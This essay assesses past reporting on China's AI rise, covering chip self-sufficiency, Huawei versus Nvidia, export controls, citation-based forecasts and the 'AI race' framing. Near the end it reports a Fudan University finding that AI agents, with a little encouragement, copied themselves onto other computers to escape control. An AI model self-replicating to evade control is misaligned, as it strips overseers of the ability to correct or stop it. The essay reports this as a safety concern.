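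Memory is an even tighter limit in 2026. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that supply data to the processor fast enough. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls on them took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects these to run out during 2026. It estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million will use a slower type of memory. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Huawei's market share overstates China's independence.

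Tsinghua Unigroup, Knight's example of the state's ambition, borrowed heavily and defaulted on its bonds in late 2020. A court put it into bankruptcy restructuring in 2021, and new owners took over in 2022. The Wuhan factory, built with state money, survived and makes flash memory under the name Yangtze Memory.

### How self-sufficient is China now?

In Caixin Global's *China's Chip Strategy for the AI Era* (2025), Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association says domestic producers supply half of the chips China consumes, up from 13.5 percent in 2013. Wei's figures and Knight's 33 percent probably measure different things, because the share could hardly have risen from 13.5 to 33 percent in only three years. The rise to half may therefore be less progress towards 80 percent than it appears.

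They also treat simple and advanced chips alike. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, argues that Chinese factories making older types of chip are now full and profitable, but that China has not closed the gap at the leading edge. Li (2026), in *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*, gives a forecast of 66 percent self-sufficiency in advanced chips by 2035, five years after the government's deadline and still short of its general target. Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*, reports that Chinese suppliers accounted for about 35 percent of the equipment in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from 25 percent a year earlier.

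The gap with Nvidia is easier to measure. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for 2026, with total output in H100 equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Leading chip for comparison | Ascend 950 | B300 |
| Peak speed at low precision (quadrillion operations a second) | 2 | 13.5 |
| Transistors per square millimetre, densest process in use | 113 million (SMIC) | 224 million (TSMC) |
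| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. Huawei's Ascend 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. Some analysts told the Associated Press that the 950 is roughly comparable to the newer H200 by some measures, which may be fair for memory.

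Huawei's answer is to link more chips together, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 system, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's racks. This helps with some work, but distant chips share slower connections, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

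### Did the controls slow China or spur it?

In August 2022 the US Commerce Department ordered Nvidia to stop selling its A100 chip to Chinese customers, which put $400 million of sales at risk, as The Wire China (2023) reported. Broader controls on chips and chipmaking equipment followed in October. Nvidia then designed weaker chips that it could still sell, and legally delivered about a million processors to China in 2024.

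In September 2023, just after Huawei began selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) wrote that the controls were clearly failing. *Backfire* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that the restrictions on Huawei only weakened American companies and strengthened Chinese innovation. Huang, whose company lost billions of dollars in sales because of the controls, has called them a "failure" (Fortune, 2025). Wei's figures fit this reading, since Chinese chip-design revenue grew by 156 percent between 2018 and 2024 and manufacturing revenue by 144 percent. Beijing was also already encouraging companies to buy domestic chips when Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 in China.

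But China had been spending heavily before the trade war. Knight described a 2014 chip investment fund that planned to raise $180 billion, so some of this growth would have happened anyway. Higher sales also don't show that the chips are catching up. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that China is falling further behind, and that the best American chips will go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to seventeen times by 2027. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports from a Shanghai AI conference that Chinese laboratories still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips abroad and lose engineering time adapting models to Chinese hardware. He thinks export controls are working in a narrow sense, but that China has adapted so thoroughly that tightening them will achieve less.

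The evidence supports Knight's trade-war forecast for chip design and for the chip market. American pressure gave Huawei and Cambricon customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In advanced manufacturing, export controls have so far slowed China more than they have sped it up, because they deny it machines that it has not yet been able to replace, despite its money and determination.

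### Chips in other countries' data centres

A Chinese company can also rent Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre without importing any. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a rule against this, which it presents as a way to stop companies getting around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China.

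Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

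Moonshot may be one of the companies affected. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, reports that Moonshot has allegedly used Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. He expected the company to keep its main training on Nvidia chips, which are faster and have more mature software, until Huawei's new system proved reliable or Nvidia's supply became too risky.

The November rule could bring that point closer. Moonshot would probably release models more slowly for a while because its engineers would have to adapt them to weaker Chinese chips. Huawei would gain a demanding customer that would expose faults in its software.

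## Was it a race, and did Knight's reporting say who would win?

American officials often justify chip controls by saying that the United States is in an AI race with China. Knight wrote about a race too, and one of his headlines included the word "showdown". But he also wrote that both countries could gain from AI and might work together on it. He expected China to catch up but did not name a winner. The only dated forecasts he published about which country would lead came from a study of research papers by the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. The institute was probably right about 2019 and 2020, but nobody can yet say whether its forecast for 2025 was right.

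### Showdown or partnership

The subtitle of "China's AI Awakening" advised the West to copy China's AI revolution instead of fearing it. MIT Technology Review's press page quotes a summary that highlighted the same advice. The "showdown" headline appeared three months later, on an article about cloud companies. In March 2018, in *China wants to shape the global future of artificial intelligence*, Knight wrote that both economies might benefit from AI, and that he expected more rivalry over who influenced its spread around the world. That October, MIT Technology Review Italia ran one of his articles with a headline saying that China and the United States might also collaborate on developing AI.

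Editors usually write headlines and subtitles, which may explain some of these swings. When Knight himself wrote of a "real race", he meant competition between cloud companies, several of which can prosper at once.

In *China vs. the US*, Knight (2018) interviewed Yasheng Huang, a Beijing-born professor at MIT's Sloan School of Management. Huang had no doubt that China was "surging ahead" in AI and big data. He said these fields suited the government's political aims, and researchers could work without privacy complaints or regulation slowing them down. But he thought China was losing more from the trade war because its growth was already slowing. He also thought it depended heavily on the United States, Japan and South Korea for key components.

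Huang expected tighter American immigration rules to hurt the United States more than China, since so much of MIT's research involved Chinese students and professors. He accepted that there might be some spies among them, but thought the answer was better policing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) partly supports his worry. The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Those figures imply that about half of the fall since 2017 came in that one year. The United States still has more AI talent than any other country, and better jobs elsewhere may account for part of the decline.

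### The Allen Institute's forecasts

In *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, Cady and Etzioni analysed more than two million AI papers published up to the end of 2018. They ranked each year's papers by number of citations and counted how many of the top 50, 10 and 1 percent had an author at an American or a Chinese institution. A paper with authors in both countries counted for both. In the top 10 percent, the American share fell from 47 percent in 1982 to 29 percent in 2018, while China's rose to 26.5 percent.

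Cady and Etzioni made their forecast by fitting a straight line to each country's share over the previous five years and extending the two lines until they crossed. The time until they cross is roughly the gap divided by the rate at which it is closing. In the top 10 percent the gap was only 2.5 percentage points, so the lines met in early 2020, and a modest error in the rate would have moved the date by months. In the top 1 percent the lines met in 2025, which required extending a five-year trend for seven more years. They expected China to pass the United States in the top 50 percent during 2019.

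The Allen Institute used a crude method to sort papers by country. It treated any institution with a website ending in .com or .edu as American, so Alibaba counted as American and the institute itself, at allenai.org, did not. Microsoft's Beijing laboratory was missing from its list of top Chinese institutions, perhaps because of a fault in the data. The institute considered the error from company websites small, since fewer than 2 percent of Chinese papers had an author at a .com address. It also found that China had passed the United States in the total number of AI papers in 2006, long before the 2017 plan.

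Knight reported the three forecast dates correctly in MIT Technology Review, but under a headline that China might overtake the United States with the best AI research "in just two years". The forecasts were for the same year, the next year and six years ahead. Most readers would take "the best AI research" to mean the top 1 percent, for which the forecast was six years.

Knight also asked Kai-Fu Lee, who thought the study might overstate things. Lee agreed that China had momentum, "but the time horizon is farther out". He said the United States still had most of the world's most influential AI scientists and was far ahead in best-paper awards at major conferences. He also asked whether deep learning would have existed without Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of its pioneers, who worked in Canada and the United States. Oren Etzioni, who led the institute, wanted the US government to increase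 research funding urgently and to guarantee visas for AI students and experts. Knight opened the article with White House plans to cut science spending, presenting the study largely as a warning to the government.

### What later counts found

The forecast for the top 50 percent almost certainly came true. China already published more papers, and CSET found that by 2019 it had matched the United States even in the top 5 percent. That also suggests the forecast for the top 10 percent was about right or slightly late. But the Allen Institute titled its May 2021 update of the study "China is closing in on the US in AI research", which does not suggest a clear Chinese lead.

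The top 1 percent is harder to judge. According to Stanford HAI, China's share of the 100 most-cited AI papers rose from 33 in 2021 to 41 in 2024. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which draws on the same Stanford report, says China and the United States together had most of the 100. BestHub's *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* also gives the United States 41, but it is a second-hand summary and therefore weak evidence for a tie. The top 100 is also a much smaller group than the top 1 percent, which would have been about 1,430 papers in 2018. Papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations.

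China is well ahead on broader measures for 2024. Fortune (2026) reports the two countries' shares of AI citations from the Stanford index, and CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S.* reports their shares of papers. The table lists these shares with the other counts.

| Measure | Year | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited 10% of papers | 2018 | 26.5% | 29% | Cady and Etzioni |
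| Most-cited 5% of papers | 2019 | Level | Level | CSET |
| Papers at 13 top conferences | 2019 | 31% | 51% | CSET |
| All AI papers | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | CIW |
| All AI citations | 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% | Fortune |
| Notable AI models | 2025 | 30 | 50 | Stanford HAI |

If the 2024 shares cover the same set of papers, the average American paper received about one and a half times as many citations as the average Chinese one. So China leads in total citations because it publishes more papers.

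The counts disagree partly because researchers define an AI paper differently. The Allen Institute used journal and conference papers that Microsoft's database had labelled as AI. CSET also included preprints, which companies such as OpenAI often use to announce results. The totals also depend on how researchers count joint papers. American and Chinese researchers co-wrote 24 percent of each country's most-cited papers in 2019, and both countries get credit for those. Citation habits may also favour China. Its most-cited papers received only 35 percent of their citations from abroad, and a country with many researchers can produce many citations at home.

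CSET's findings support Lee's objection about originality. American researchers had an outsized share of the top papers on transformers and on deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Those methods became the basis of today's language models. China's strengths were in computer vision and in uses of AI for surveillance and industry, but a citation count gives papers in all these areas the same weight.

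The gap at conferences has since closed. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reports that in 2025 China presented more papers than the United States at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, and that Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor. Lee's point about awards has also weakened, because Alibaba researchers won one of that year's best-paper awards, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

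Paper counts have also become a poorer guide to who leads in AI. They covered much of the important work in 2019 but left out a good deal of it by 2026. Companies made more than 90 percent of notable models in 2025, and the leading laboratories now withhold details of how they train their best ones.

### A contest over rules

Knight's March 2018 article covered a different kind of rivalry, over technical standards. China's planners had noted how American standards bodies shaped the internet and did not want the same to happen with AI. Jeffrey Ding, who had translated the Chinese experts' report on the subject, told Knight that AI was the first technology in which China had "a real chance to set the rules of the game". If Chinese companies followed Chinese standards and sold their services abroad, those standards would spread to other countries.

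In May 2019 MIT Technology Review reported on the Beijing AI Principles, a code of ethics from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is backed by China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. A republished extract has no byline, so it is safer to credit the article to the magazine than to Knight. The principles called for respect for privacy, dignity, freedom and rights, and the magazine found them remarkably similar to Western codes. It was surprised that people in Chinese policy circles were willing to discuss these issues, but acknowledged that readers could easily dismiss the talk as insincere. Five months later the US government put SenseTime and other Chinese firms on the Entity List over Xinjiang. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* judges, though, that China has since passed AI laws more aggressively than the United States.

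In July 2026, President Xi Jinping announced in Shanghai an international body founded by China, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all of them as Global South countries, a group that it says includes Russia as well as Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. China has also outlined plans for about 5,000 training places through regional groupings such as the African Union.

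Ding was right that China had a chance, but so far it has won followers more than it has set rules for everyone. Chatham House argues that the effort would lack force without China's popular open-weight models, and Alibaba's Qwen models have had nearly a billion downloads. Chinese agencies have reportedly discussed whether to restrict downloads of such models abroad. Doing so would weaken their best means of spreading China's influence.

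### Is "race" the right word?

In April 2019, a month after the "two years" headline, MIT Technology Review published Ding's argument that Westerners had a "hyped-up view" of Chinese AI. According to The China Project, he cited Chinese writers who had looked closely at the country's AI giants and found smaller research teams and less sophisticated algorithms than most people believed. He blamed a language gap. Most Chinese researchers can read English, and translators quickly put Western advances into Chinese, but few people translate Chinese work for Western readers.

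Later critics have asked who benefits from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says American fears of losing the race began with China's 2017 plan. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun a vast project to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any mental task a person can). He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up, and one official concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that limits on face recognition would leave America behind China. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would give China the lead.

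Transformer also argues that the story gets China wrong. The government's main AI strategy, the AI+ plan, does not mention AGI, and the state has not tried to pool the country's computing power for one large project. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, makes a similar point in *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026). He calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", because it is mainly trying to use AI in factories, hospitals and government offices.

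Knight's reporting could be used in the same way, and Lee's investment firm had cited his 2017 feature as a sign that China would soon overtake America. But companies can profit from a claim that is true, and Transformer grants that some people who talk of a race have legitimate concerns. The State Council described AI as a field of international competition in 2017, and the AI+ plan calls it "a new focus of international competition", as Perry World House points out. R. David Edelman of MIT, a former White House official who spoke alongside Chan, thought that Americans used the race more as a justification for policies, while in China it was more "baked into the dynamic". Chan himself wants the United States to stay ahead in hacking and cyber defence. He said it would be bad for America if China were first to have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos and could test it on American defences.

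Much of the dispute is about whether being first would settle the contest. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. On this view, a short lead could become permanent, and "race" would be the right word. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts this. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow soon after any American breakthrough, as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb, unless the first country's advantage were immediately decisive.

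Without such a finish line, who is winning depends on what people count. Edelman expects the United States to stay ahead in the most capable models. Chan agrees about software but expects faster progress in China on robots and self-driving vehicles, because it has the parts suppliers and the factories that would use these machines. This split forecast fits the evidence better than a forecast of one overall winner, since Chinese models are only months behind American ones. It also fits most of what Knight wrote between 2017 and 2019, though not the "two years" headline.

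### Joint papers and shared worries

Ding also wrote in his 2019 article that AI research had gained greatly from cooperation between the two countries. The China Project thought this would be the first of his points to go out of date, because Washington was considering export controls that could affect research. Joint work has lasted better than The China Project expected. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that Chinese and American researchers wrote more than 46,000 AI papers together in a decade, more than any other pair of countries.

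Knight returned to the subject in January 2026 in a WIRED article, *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI Than You Think*. He used an OpenAI coding model to search the NeurIPS 2025 papers for authors' institutions, and checked as many of the results as he could by hand. Of 5,290 papers, 141 had authors in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 the year before. The number rose slightly while the share fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent, which fits Knight's description of collaboration as fairly constant. He also found that 63 papers with American authors used Alibaba's Qwen, and 106 with Chinese authors used Meta's Llama models.

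In March 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference, whose foundation is in San Diego, announced that they would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions, then reversed the decision.

In June Knight attended a large AI conference in Beijing, which he described in *I Met With China's Top AI Experts. They're Freaking Out, Too*. The sessions covered subjects such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly make themselves more capable. He told a WIRED podcast in August that safety was a major theme there and also came up often when he visited companies and laboratories. Chinese researchers feared the same things as Americans, including hackers misusing AI agents and agents getting out of control. A professor at Fudan University in Shanghai found that, with a little encouragement, agents would copy themselves onto other computers to escape control. Knight got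 the impression that people in China felt they were competing with the United States but did not think they had to beat it to succeed. He also called American cuts to science funding "the biggest scandal". He had opened his article on the Allen Institute study with the same concern seven years earlier.

People at a conference with safety as a main theme are more likely than most to worry about it, and Chinese officials have sounded less alarmed. In September, China dismissed the latest American warnings about human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The columnist, Catherine Thorbecke, thought Beijing was more afraid that people would use AI to tear society apart. But a contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* saw signs in Xi's July speech of growing concern that AI systems might behave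 unpredictably. By October, the government had issued a safety framework warning that AI might begin to accelerate its own development, Thorbecke reported in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).
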